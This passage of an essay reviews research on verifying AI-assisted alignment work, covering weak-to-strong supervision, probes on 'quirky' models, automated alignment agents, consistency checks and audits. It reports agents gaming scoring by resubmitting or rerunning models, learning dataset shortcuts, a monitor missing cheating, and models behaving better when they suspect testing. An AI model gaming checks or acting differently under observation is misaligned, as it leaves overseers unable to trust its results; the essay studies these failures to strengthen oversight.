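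Some of that score comes from selection, because the agents could keep submitting until a result looked good. The researchers also applied two of the agents' ideas to other data, which is a fairer test. The better one worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it added half a point, which could be noise.

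*Trust Functions* (2026) filters the weak teacher's labels instead. A small network uses the teacher's activations to predict which labels are correct, and the student learns only from the labels predicted to be correct. Across general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, this matched and sometimes exceeded training on correct labels. Such a network normally needs some known answers to learn from, so the method may be harder to use in a field that has none.

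Methods that read activations also show some easy-to-hard generalisation. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) recounts that probes on the models' middle layers often found the right answer regardless of the output. Mallen's best probe recovered 89% of the lost ability to tell true answers from false ones, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on.

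These results carry over to human supervision only if people's mistakes resemble those of the weak or quirky models. Scattered mistakes are hard for a student to learn, so it tends to learn the correct pattern instead. But if engineers always miss the same kind of subtle bug, a capable student can learn to miss it too. No one can calculate the gap recovered for whale codas either, because the formula requires a student trained on correct labels.

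### Research that people cannot easily judge

AI developers increasingly use agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this research could lead developers to believe a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how well a laboratory test of honesty predicts a model's behaviour elsewhere.

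They give several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch than errors in human research:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what the test is for.
- Agents with the same training tend to make the same errors.
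- Agents produce more work than people can review carefully.
- Some future arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

A second task that people judge badly is combining many pieces of evidence. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if a new model is safe as if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 2^10, or 1,024, which lowers the chance of danger from 50% to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption they all share is false, and that a dangerous model would then produce all ten results anyway. The likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, so the chance of danger is still at least 9%. Even if each paper is correct given its assumptions, treating the papers as independent would make the overall conclusion far too confident.

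Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing remedies are enough. Developers can train agents on easier tasks but can't measure whether the skill carries over to a task nobody can grade. Debate and similar methods divide a question into parts but have no good way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another.

Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that much alignment work is easier to judge than this, because its empirical part looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues accept that scientists correct their mistakes over time, but point out that they do so by trying ideas and seeing some fail. Developers who release a dangerous model by mistake may not get a second attempt.

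According to *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic expects automation to arrive gradually, which would let developers improve their safeguards with each model. He concedes that tasks requiring research taste could delay the work. His argument is persuasive if each generation's errors show up while they are still harmless, but weaker if an error stays hidden until a much more capable model acts on it.

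The strongest evidence for automation comes from a study that leaves out the hard cases. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) covers ten faults that public tests can measure, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train these faults out of small models. For all ten, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

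Experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 2 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

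The study also shows that a method can pass a check and still do damage. The agents' methods had to preserve the models' general abilities, but the test for this could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed but lowered the models' scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to research that people can't measure. Their work shows that agents can already repair known faults, which answers part of the argument, but a developer still has to judge whether those faults are the important ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying that kind of judgement on finished research projects too recent for the model to have seen, which would be a known-answer test.

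### How training affects each check

| Check | What training on it can produce | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | A method that rejects only the wrong answers used as controls | New controls made after training |
| Known-answer tests | Memorised answers and shortcuts | Secret cases from a different source |
| Consistency | False answers that fit together | New kinds of consistency question |
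| Agreement | Errors that the models share | Judges that played no part in training |
| Prediction | Accurate forecasts from a wrong account | Events that happen after the claim is fixed, where rival accounts differ |
| Playback | Sounds that attract animals but have no known meaning | Another team testing stated predictions in several contexts |
| Laboratory experiments | Products that fool one instrument | Another laboratory with a different instrument |
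| Formal proof | A proof of the wrong statement, or one that exploits a bug | A statement fixed beforehand and several independent checkers |
| Debate | Arguments that persuade the judge | Measuring the judge's accuracy again on new, solved disputes |

Formal proof holds up best because its false pass rate is very low. If a wrong proof had one chance in a trillion of passing, a million random attempts would have one chance in a million of producing a false success. That calculation doesn't apply to a system that searches for bugs in the checker, and the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture shows that such bugs have existed.

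Consistency checks lose their value as evidence much more easily. One method that Wen and colleagues' agents invented rewards a model for preferring the same one of two replies when their order is swapped. After developers train a model this way, they can't use the same swap as independent evidence that its judgements are right.

Secret data helps only if it differs enough from the training data. On the mathematics problems, the agents found that the most frequent answer was often correct, and on the coding problems they learned to recognise which model had written a solution. Shortcuts like these also worked on the harder problems the researchers had set aside, so Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

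Chen and colleagues followed this advice with three layers of tests. The agents saw their scores on the first. The researchers used a second, hidden test to choose among the leading methods. They then ran a final audit that did not affect any choice. The agents also had to describe each method before seeing its result, so they could not invent a justification afterwards.

A separate program scored the methods, and a monitor checked them for cheating afterwards. The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault. The rate is low, but it includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor ran on the same Claude model as the agents.

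People outside the project can catch errors that its own monitors share, by rerunning an experiment with their own equipment or questioning the people in charge. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors ask researchers to explain AI-assisted work without help from an AI. If the researchers can't, the work would stop until they can. These audits would expose researchers who approve work they haven't understood, but people can understand an argument well and still share its mistaken assumption.

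Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in an audit may not continue outside it.

Even a secret audit becomes part of the training if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes. Suppose an audit misses a dangerous model 10% of the time, and the developers make a superficial change after each failure and try again. If each attempt is independent, a model that remains dangerous has a 52% chance of passing within seven attempts. Developers can keep a second audit in reserve, but they will need a third if they retrain the model in response to the second.
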